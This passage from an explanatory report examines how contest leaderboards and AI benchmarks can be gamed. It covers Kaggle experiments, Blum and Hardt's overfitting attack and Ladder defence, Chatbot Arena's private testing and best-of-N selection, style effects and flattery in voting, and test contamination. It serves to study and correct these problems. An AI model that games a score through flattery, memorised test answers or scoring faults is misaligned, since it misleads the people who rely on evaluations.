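Every student played eight games in which they saw only their own draws, and eight in which they also saw the highest score so far. Half the sessions began with one kind of game and half with the other. The number of draws measures effort, and the winning score measures quality. Students could not game the score because the only way to improve it was to pay for another draw.

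A high leading score discourages both players from drawing again, which is easiest to see in the last period. The player who is behind will pay $1 for a draw only if it is worth more than that, which depends on the chance of overtaking the leader. For the leader, another draw only protects against being overtaken, so it helps only if both players beat the current best score and the leader's new number is higher.

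In the table, the value of a draw is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the $10 prize, assuming each player responds sensibly to the other.

| Best score so far | Chance that one draw beats it | Value of a draw to the player behind | Value of a draw to the leader | Who should draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | $4.23 | $1.84 | Both |
| 12 | 22% | $2.23 | $0.25 | Only the player behind |
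| 20 | 8% | $0.82 | $0 | Neither |

The leader should stop once the best score passes about 6.4, and the player behind should stop once it passes about 18.4. The same principle applies in earlier periods, but players have to plan further ahead.

Without the leaderboard, each player should keep drawing until their own score passes about 12, whatever the opponent has. Suppose one player has 8 and the other has 25. A draw gives the first player only a 4% chance of taking the lead, so it is worth about 44 cents, less than the dollar it costs. The player would stop if a leaderboard showed how far behind they were, but without one they keep paying. These extra draws usually waste the player's money, but a few beat 25, which benefits the contest's organiser.

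In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) repeated the experiment with 172 new students in groups of four, who competed for $30. The table compares both experiments' results with the theory's predictions.

| Average per game | Own score only | With leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Draws, two players | 8.50 (predicted 8.36) | 7.54 (predicted 6.34) |
| Winning score, two players | 22.87 (predicted 23.42) | 21.47 (predicted 21.84) |
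| Draws, four players | 18.83 (predicted 26.17) | 14.93 (predicted 21.40) |

The leaderboard reduced draws by 11% in pairs and by 21% in groups of four. It also lowered the winning score in pairs by 6%. All these differences were statistically significant. The fall in draws among pairs was about half as large as predicted, mainly because players with a leaderboard drew more often than they should have. Some may have disliked giving up, even when the odds were against them.

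Players also responded to their position roughly as the theory predicts. In the last period of the two-player game, when the best score was 15 or less, players who were behind drew 63% of the time and leaders drew 20% of the time.

Ranks instead raised effort in Gill and colleagues' laboratory experiment, but participants there were not competing for a prize, and working harder cost them no money. Hudja and colleagues' players paid for every attempt and could see when another one was probably not worth the money.

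### Why the results differ

The laboratory result contradicts the Kaggle estimates less than it seems to, partly because the contests differed in length. Hudja and colleagues note that their prediction reverses when a contest has a very large number of periods, because a player who falls behind has plenty of time to catch up. The Kaggle contests lasted 82 days on average, and the better teams made about 40 submissions each.

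Skill matters too, because Kaggle teams differ greatly in ability and the model's gains came from the stronger teams. The laboratory players all drew from the same range of numbers. Kaggle teams can also learn from a rival's high score that a better solution exists, whereas laboratory players learn nothing from one about their own chances of drawing a high number, since they already know the odds.

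The evidence therefore supports leaderboards more for long contests between teams of varied ability than for short contests between equals. It is not very strong in either case, because the estimate for real contests comes from a model and the cleanest experiment used a game of chance.

Organisers can also change when they award the prize money. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) propose prizes that depend on what happens during the contest, rather than only on the final ranking. Using both a model and a randomised trial, they found that such prizes can significantly improve results.

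### How repeated submissions can spoil a score

More submissions usually mean more effort, but each public score also reveals a little about the hidden answers. Adaptive overfitting happens when a contestant uses earlier scores to choose later submissions and gradually fits the program to the particular test records. It can happen to an honest contestant who tries 50 small changes that make no real difference and keeps the ones that raise the public score. Those changes helped only by luck, so they will not raise the private score.

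Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises a public score without any knowledge of the problem. Suppose every correct answer is either yes or no:

1. The attacker submits many lists of random answers. Each list gets about half of them right, and some do slightly better by luck.
2. The attacker keeps every list that scored above 50%.
3. For each test record, the attacker takes the answer that most of these lists gave.
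4. The attacker submits the resulting list.

Each list the attacker kept matches the public answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 public records, 1,000 random submissions would raise the public score from 50% to about 61%, by a standard approximation. The final list would still be right only half the time on the private records. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public records and 8,000 others, and the public score became badly misleading in the same way.

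The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions doubles it. Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, which slows the attack. At ten a day, as in the student trial, 1,000 submissions would take more than three months.

### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that reveals less. Their rule, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower numbers are better:

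1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. When a team makes a submission, the organiser calculates its error on the public records but does not show it yet.
3. If the error is lower than the team's last displayed error by more than the margin, the organiser displays the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, the organiser displays the old error again.

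Here is an example with a margin of one percentage point. The first submission always gets a score.

| Submission | Error on public records | Needed for a new score | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.1% | any error | 20% |
| Second | 19.6% | below 19% | 20% |
| Third | 18.7% | below 19% | 19% |
| Fourth | 18.2% | below 18% | 19% |

The second and fourth submissions improved on the ones before, but the team can't tell, because improvements this small may be luck. With this margin, the displayed error can fall at most about 100 times no matter how often the team submits, so the team can learn only a limited amount about the answers.

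Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's displayed scores stay close to the truth even if a team tries as hard as it can to distort them. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the possible error by ten under ordinary scoring, but by less than 1.3 under their guarantee for the Ladder.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance because improvements tend to shrink as a contest goes on. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the margin from the data. It compares a new submission with the team's best one, record by record, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much of the difference could be luck. If the two submissions make nearly all the same mistakes, a small improvement is enough.

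They tested this version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The rankings hardly changed, apart from a few swaps in the top ten. This contest had shown little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does no harm in an ordinary contest. The evidence that it helps when overfitting is a problem comes from the simulated attack.

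Blum and Hardt also used the private data to test whether the top submission on the public leaderboard was better than the next nine. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it. The order at the top of a leaderboard can therefore be largely due to luck, even if nobody has overfitted.

Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. A person who opens several accounts gets separate feedback on each, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works because the Ladder still reveals the exact score of each new best submission. It proposes showing an estimate from a random resample of the public records instead,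 which makes the exact score harder to exploit.

The Ladder may also reduce effort. A team that makes ten small but real improvements might see the same score ten times and give up. Blum and Hardt suggest that requiring a clear improvement might instead encourage better submissions, but they did not test this. In the student trial, hiding scores altogether was associated with far fewer submissions, so organisers who adopt the Ladder may want to watch for a smaller drop.

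### How much overfitting happens in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. If contestants had fitted their programs to the public records, public scores should have been clearly better than private ones. The researchers were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had already offered one explanation, that contestants who use the public score only to check whether a new program is clearly better than their last are in effect following the Ladder rule. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points to another, citing work that found overfitting much harder when a program has to choose between many categories instead of two. Kaggle's rules probably help too. Because the private score decides the prize, contestants who overfit hurt their own chances, and experienced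 ones have good reason to distrust a small rise in the public score. People have no such reason for caution when the score displayed on a leaderboard is itself the reward.

Later evidence also mostly suggests that the damage in large contests is small. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move together over time, although both vary considerably. It still describes overfitting to the public leaderboard as a risk.

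Researchers have also made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections long used as benchmarks. Programs scored 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new images rather than to adaptive overfitting, in which developers fit their programs to the old test. A lower score on new data is therefore not enough to show adaptive overfitting.

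*MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a leaderboard for document-search programs. The top program on the public queries would be expected to come third or fourth on a private set. But the private set had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so a good program can easily lose two or three places by chance.

Repeated scoring also does the most harm when the test set is small. The ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, even though contestants never saw the tasks. A system that can solve half of all such puzzles will typically score between 40% and 60% on a set of 100. If many equally good systems take the test, the top scorer will look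 much better than it is. The same can happen when an AI company tests many versions privately and publishes only the best.

### A contest with 11 public scenarios

The AssetOpsBench challenge, held in autumn 2025, had an even smaller test. Its entrants were AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. The agents worked on tasks involving industrial equipment, such as identifying which faults in a cooling unit its temperature sensors could detect. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*.

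All teams had to use the same language model. They could change only how the agent drew up its plan in the planning track, and only how it carried out a plan in the execution track. Of the 149 registered teams, 11 earned a place in the final ranking, which required a valid score in both tracks.

The public score was the percentage of 11 scenarios that an agent completed. The organisers did not show teams the wording of the scenarios, but teams learned which ones their agent had passed and received marks for six aspects of its work, such as whether it had retrieved the right data. The organisers took the 11 scenarios from a published collection of 141, so the scenarios were not fully hidden and contamination was possible.

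Leaderboard scores barely reflected extra effort. Each scenario was worth about nine percentage points, so small differences in ability could not show up. Four teams tied for first place in the planning track with 72.73%, or 8 scenarios out of 11. One of them had made only cosmetic changes to the organisers' starter code, while another had written instructions for the agent about 12 times as long. Most ranked teams reached their best score within five submissions, and one submitted 31 planning entries without improving after the fifth.

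The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 new scenarios.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries tested | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The hidden test partly broke the tie in the planning track. Of the three tied entries whose hidden-test scores were published, one completed 7 of the new scenarios and the other two completed 6. In the execution track, the leader on the public leaderboard fell from 8 scenarios to 5 on the hidden test, while two teams that had completed 5 rose to 7.

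Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance, but the data can't support such a firm conclusion. With only 13 entries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. Luck also has a large effect on a score out of 11, so scores on two tests of this size could differ widely even if no team had overfitted. The average execution score hardly fell, which is some evidence against widespread overfitting in that track.

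Overfitting is a more plausible explanation in the planning track, where scores fell by 11 points on average. But the organisers had chosen each team's highest-scoring entry, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat by chance alone, and the new scenarios may have been harder. One of the tied entries also fell from 8 scenarios to 6, although its available code matched the starter template. If the team submitted that code, tailoring to the public scenarios can't explain the fall.

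The hidden scores affected the prizes less than they would have on Kaggle, where only hidden data decide the winner. In each track, the public score counted for 60% of the result and the hidden score for 30%. The winning team, Smart Maintenance Crew, completed 5 of the 11 hidden scenarios in each track. BlueCube completed 6 in planning and 7 in execution but finished fourth. Under Kaggle's rule, BlueCube would have beaten Smart Maintenance Crew.

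The last 10% was supposed to come from a measure called t-match, which assessed the meaning of the agents' answers. The organisers combined it with the other scores on the wrong scale, from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams, which were 0.23 points apart. Patel and colleagues also tried 80 combinations of scale and track weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

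Patel and colleagues recommend using more scenarios or giving partial credit. For an agent that can complete half of all such tasks, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with 11 scenarios and about 10 with 100, and hiding the scenarios does not reduce it.

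## Chatbot Arena: private testing and selective publication

Visitors to Arena's website can type any question or request, so developers have no fixed set of questions to learn. Two anonymous AI models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026.

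Arena ranks models by a rating calculated from these votes. The rating is meant to reflect how useful a model is, but votes measure usefulness only partly. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects may prefer a clear, friendly answer to a correct one because they can't tell which is correct. Arena also has no equivalent of Kaggle's private score, so the public rating is what developers compete for.

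### From votes to a rating

Counting wins alone would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that also serves to rank athletes and video-game players. It gives each AI model i a positive strength, π_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena looks for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Here is an example with three models, in which A and C never meet:

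1. A beats B in 60 of 100 battles. Its odds are 60 to 40, so A is 1.5 times as strong as B.
2. B beats C in 80 of 120 battles. Its odds are 80 to 40, so B is twice as strong as C.
3. If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 3.
4. The chance that A would beat C is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

The published score puts these strengths on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If C has 1,000 points, B has about 1,120 and A about 1,191. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of battles, and one with a 10-point lead just over 51%.

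Step 4 assumes that the battles between A and B are similar to those between B and C. If A beat B mostly on poetry and B beat C mostly on code, the 75% could be far off.

The scores also contain random error. By a standard approximation, a model with 1,200 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about 10 points, so its score could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given every model's margin of error. For example, a model with a likely score between 1,486 and 1,504 could be ranked anywhere from first to third if its two closest rivals have ranges of 1,492 to 1,508 and 1,470 to 1,490. These ranges don't allow for a developer who tested many versions and published the one that scored highest by luck.

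### The best of 27 versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some developers had been testing many versions in this way. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models still being tested, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site itself in early 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 anonymous model versions from Meta in March 2025 alone, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that work with images. Google had 10 private versions between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Arena gave developers the results privately and did not require them to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

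The researchers had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder points out that the study was led by Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

Best-of-N selection can raise a score by luck alone. The table shows how far the highest score would exceed the true one on average if all the versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points.

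| Versions tested | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few versions add the most to the chosen version's score. With 27 versions, the chosen one would appear to win about 53% of battles against a model that is really its equal. That advantage is small for a user, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close. Even when each developer submits only one model, the top-ranked model tends to have benefited from luck.

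Real versions differ because developers train them on different data or with different settings, so the version with the highest score tends to be one that voters actually prefer. The next table again assumes 27 versions and a standard error of 10 points, but the versions' true scores now vary, with the standard deviation shown in the first column.

| Spread of true scores | Lead of the highest score over the average version | Genuine part | Luck |
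|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

More votes per version would reduce the part of the score gain that comes from luck but leave the genuine part. A gain is genuine here if new voters would also prefer the version. They might prefer it because it is more often right or because it is more flattering, so part of a genuine gain can still come from gaming.

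The genuine part can also mislead anyone comparing two companies. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers. One had weaker models on average but tested several and published the best, while the other had better models but submitted only one. The weaker developer can finish ahead. Its published model may deserve its place, but its rival might have had a better one that it never tested.

How much private testing raises scores in practice is uncertain, because only the developers know how much their versions differed. Singh and colleagues give the simulated gain as about 50 points for 20 versions in one part of their paper and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. If the versions' measured scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation would have to be about 27 points to produce the first gain and about 65 to produce the second.

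The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model to Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. That 17-point gap is within the normal range of chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

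Private testing of several versions appears to have begun before 2025. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead on 21 November. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could develop a new model so quickly, so Google had probably been testing several at once. According to Arena, the site had run more than 300 pre-release tests by May 2025, compared with just over 400 evaluations of public models.

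### Votes and prompts as training data

A developer whose model is in a battle also sees what the user asked. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Arena's battles and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

These shares depend partly on how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Private versions also bring in more data. When the researchers increased their versions on the site from one to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

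Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-copies are included. That is too few for a model to do well by memorising answers, but a developer can also learn from a large sample of prompts which subjects and styles of question to prepare for.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help. They trained three versions of the same small language model, varying only the share of examples from Arena battles in the final training. Another AI model then judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

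| Training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data raised the win rate by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena-like prompts.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Training on real users' requests clearly helps with similar requests. But the multiple-choice test measures knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in earlier training. A model could become much better at explaining or following instructions without scoring higher on that test. A more direct test would use open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena. If the model also improved on those questions, the Arena data would have raised quality.

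The experiment also shows only what developers could gain. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use their Arena data, but did not observe any company doing so.

### Models that disappear

Arena cannot keep every old model in its battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of the models with downloadable weights, 89% of the fully open-source models and 80% of the proprietary ones.

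A model removed from Chatbot Arena keeps a score based on the prompts users submitted while it was there. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so the score of a model removed in 2023 would barely reflect excellent Russian.

Removing a model can also change how the remaining models rank. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. When they removed one model at that point, the final order of the four changed. They had invented the win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on Arena.

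### Arena's reply

Arena published a detailed reply and said it was working with the researchers to amend the paper. Singh and colleagues' May 2025 version addresses several of Arena's objections.

Arena objected that the simulated 100-point advantage came from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. It estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fall to zero as new votes came in. That estimate is plausible for the part of the advantage due to luck, since the standard approximation gives about 14 points for the same case. The revised paper describes a simulation that generates individual battles and calculates ratings from them, but its result still depends on how much the versions differ.

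New votes correct a lucky score more slowly than the reply might suggest. If a version's score is 20 points too high by luck after its first 1,200 votes, and those votes continue to count, it will still be 7.5 points too high after another 2,000 votes.

Arena regards any lasting gain as real improvement and says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. LMArena later made the same case, calling it positive when pre-release testing helps models suit people's preferences. This defence is fair if the leaderboard is presented as a measure of those preferences, but weaker if readers take a high rank as evidence of accuracy.

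**Identical models.** Arena pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. It also objected that the paper had omitted the margins, which the revised version includes. Arena is right about the noise, but a developer can exploit it by publishing the higher of two scores.

**Open models.** Arena said that the paper had put open models' share at 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama, and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The revised paper reports separate shares for fully open-source models and models with downloadable weights. Together they come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

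**Equal treatment.** Arena said that it lets any developer test as many versions as its system can handle, and that large companies test more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count only four Cohere versions on the main leaderboard, all part of their own experiments, but Arena's figure includes image models.

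The two sides also disagree about whether the rule was secret. Arena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and an earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, does allow developers to test such models anonymously. But in its reply, Arena promises that a future policy will state explicitly that developers may test several versions. A small laboratory could therefore have read the old policy without realising that it could enter ten versions and keep the best.

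**Training on Arena data.** Arena objected that the 112% gain came from a fixed test judged by an AI rather than by human voters. The revised abstract names the test, ArenaHard, as the source. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's rankings. That correlation describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt, so human voters might have seen a smaller or larger improvement.

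Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, because users enjoy the site more that way. This policy explains much of the difference in how much data companies receive, but the difference still has an effect. A company with a leading model receives more prompts, which may help it build the next leading model.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of the models, Maverick, entered Arena's leaderboard in second place. But the version on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised for human preference.

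Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for people to inspect and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked around 32nd. Arena also said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers, and that it would tighten the policy.

Voters really did prefer the experimental version's answers, so new votes would not have corrected its score as they would a score inflated by lucky best-of-N selection. The score misled people because it belonged to a different model from the one they could use. A developer who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a model that voters liked much less.

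It is unclear whether the experimental version was also worse in other ways. A company can tune a model to please voters without making it less accurate, and the fall in rank shows only how much that tuning helped it win votes. The timing makes it plausible that Meta chose the experimental version for its Arena score, but the count of 27 private versions does not prove it.

### Correcting for length and formatting

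Before Llama 4, users had noticed that some small models ranked surprisingly high. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, looked into this in *Does style matter?* (2024), suspecting that voters were rewarding long answers with headings, bold type and lists.

The correction adds these features to the rating calculation, which ordinarily bases a model's chance of winning only on the two models' strengths. It uses the votes to estimate how much each difference in length and formatting between the two answers affects that chance. A model's corrected score reflects how often it would be expected to win if both answers had the same style.

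The correction measures each difference in proportion to the total. For length, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

- Answers of 600 and 200 words differ by 400 / 800, or 0.5.
- Answers of 520 and 500 words differ by 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02.
- Answers of 40 and 20 words differ by 20 / 60, or about 0.33.

A gap of 20 words therefore counts for much more between short answers than between long ones. (LMSYS counts tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, but the principle is the same.)

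Length mattered far more than formatting. Its estimated effect was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If these effects are per standard deviation of each feature, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of battles against an equally good opponent. That is worth about 43 points, twice the gain from luck when testing 27 versions in the example above.

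The table shows how the correction changed some models' ranks in August 2024. Models could share a rank when their margins of error overlapped. The "hard prompts" are a more demanding subset of users' requests.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1st, unchanged | 1st, unchanged |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
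| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th, unchanged | 4th to 3rd |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell furthest, which suggests that their original rankings owed more to style than the other models' did. The leader stayed first, so style doesn't fully explain the original ranking.

In the model of real work and gaming, the correction lowers b, the points a developer earns for work that raises only the metric. A company should therefore gain little by making its model's answers longer without improving them.

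The correction can also lower good models' scores too much. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer may win because it is better, for example when it works through a problem step by step. If good models tend to explain more, some of their quality may be counted as an effect of length. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of style and quality. Such a trial could show voters the same answer with and without headings, but length is harder to change without changing the content.

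A developer can also move on to features that the calculation leaves out, such as flattery or a cheerful tone. The site's researchers have since worked on correcting for sentiment too. In August 2025, Arena went back to uncorrected ratings for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected search votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions of a model before release. Each version appears under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and removes the version from the site. The table compares the current rules with the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

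| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Private versions' results go only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number, only the limits of Arena's system |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
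| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Arena has therefore become more open about removals but has kept the disputed practice. Its main safeguard, in place since September 2025, is to label the score of an anonymously tested model "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after release. In its reply to the paper, Arena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, so the final policy covers more cases. But the plan required 2,000 new votes, while the final policy requires only "enough".

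Readers can see from the label that they should be cautious about luck, but not how many versions the developer tried. They need that number to judge how cautious to be, because the label is the same whether the developer chose the score from 2 versions or 50.

The rules now address cases like Llama 4 more directly. A model must be publicly available to stay on the leaderboard. Arena may list a model up to two weeks before its release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions will be identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules would probably have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, or at least forced Meta to release it.

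Arena has also changed how it handles votes. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits how often very common prompts count and removes about 10% of votes. It also gave more weight to battles between models that appear less often. This reduces the influence of the most frequently shown models on the ratings, but it can't provide votes on new kinds of prompts for models no longer in battles. In September 2025, Arena began discarding votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary.

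The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, said that Arena might show new or leading models more often. The October version omits this example but still allows adjustments for users' experience. Outsiders can't tell from the wording whether the practice has changed.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens during a task, such as whether users have to correct them. These measures can also be flawed. Until 30 September, the "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out. A model could therefore score well by making ten mistakes and fixing nine, but it got no credit for making none. Arena now counts every turn of the conversation that it can judge, so a model also gets credit for being right the first time.

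### A business that ranks its customers

In September 2025, Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed results from Arena's users. By June 2026 its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $100 million, more than triple the December level. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports.

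Developers can use the paid service to test unreleased versions of their models on real users' prompts, according to the market research firm Sacra. Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, and it earns more when they test more, because they pay by usage rather than by subscription. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when debt issuers pay for the ratings.

This gives Arena a reason to avoid rules that its customers would dislike. Companies might not pay for testing if Arena published the score of every private version, because the public would see when a new model was worse than the old one. A low limit on the number of versions could also reduce sales. Arena allowed private testing long before it had a paid service, so the income cannot explain why the practice began, but it makes the practice more expensive to give up.

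Arena also has a strong reason to keep the leaderboard honest. Companies pay for its users' judgements largely because people trust the public ranking, and proof that a customer had bought a higher rank could ruin the business. This incentive discourages obvious favouritism more than small advantages that outsiders can't see.

Arena publishes the code that calculates its ratings and part of the data, so outsiders can check some of the calculation for errors. They can't see how many private versions were behind a published score or how the rejected ones did, so they can't work out how much of a model's lead came from selection. Arena could publish the number of versions each developer tested and keep the scores of the rejected ones private. Readers could then use a table like the one for 27 versions to estimate how much luck raised the published score.

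## Fixed tests for language models and training toward the benchmark

Unlike Arena, most AI benchmarks give every model the same questions. Two well-known examples are MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Anyone can download their questions and answers, so a developer can prepare a model by training it on similar problems or on the test answers themselves.

The table shows four ways to raise a score, using a test of maths word problems as the example.

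| Way to raise the score | Example | Does quality rise? |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Train a larger model on better text | Yes |
| Practice on the same kind of task | Train on thousands of other word problems | Partly |
| Training on the test items | Train on text that includes the test's own answers | Hardly at all |
| Exploiting faults in the scoring | List several numbers because the marking program accepts any answer that includes the right one | No |

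Practice for a test is hard to classify because it teaches both the subject and exam technique. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose documents for a model's main training by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. Even the closest documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a model trained this way learns mostly from related material rather than the test itself.

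Training on the test items, known as contamination, can happen by accident because developers collect much of their training text from the web. Suppose a model can solve 60% of word problems and has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500 in a test. It will get those 100 right and about 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68%.

Contamination is also hard to rule out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites work showing that a search for identical text can miss reworded questions, and that test material can enter training data through other datasets based on the benchmark. Some developers therefore look for more than exact copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test questions for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. A check like this can't find test questions in text used at an earlier stage of training.

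### How much practice can explain

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much training on the kind of task being tested affects scores. They tested 56 language models and compared those from before November 2023 with later ones. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention methods such as adding question-and-answer examples to a model's main training.

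Models trained with more computing power usually score higher, so the researchers compared older and newer models trained with the same amount. The newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already had some similar training.

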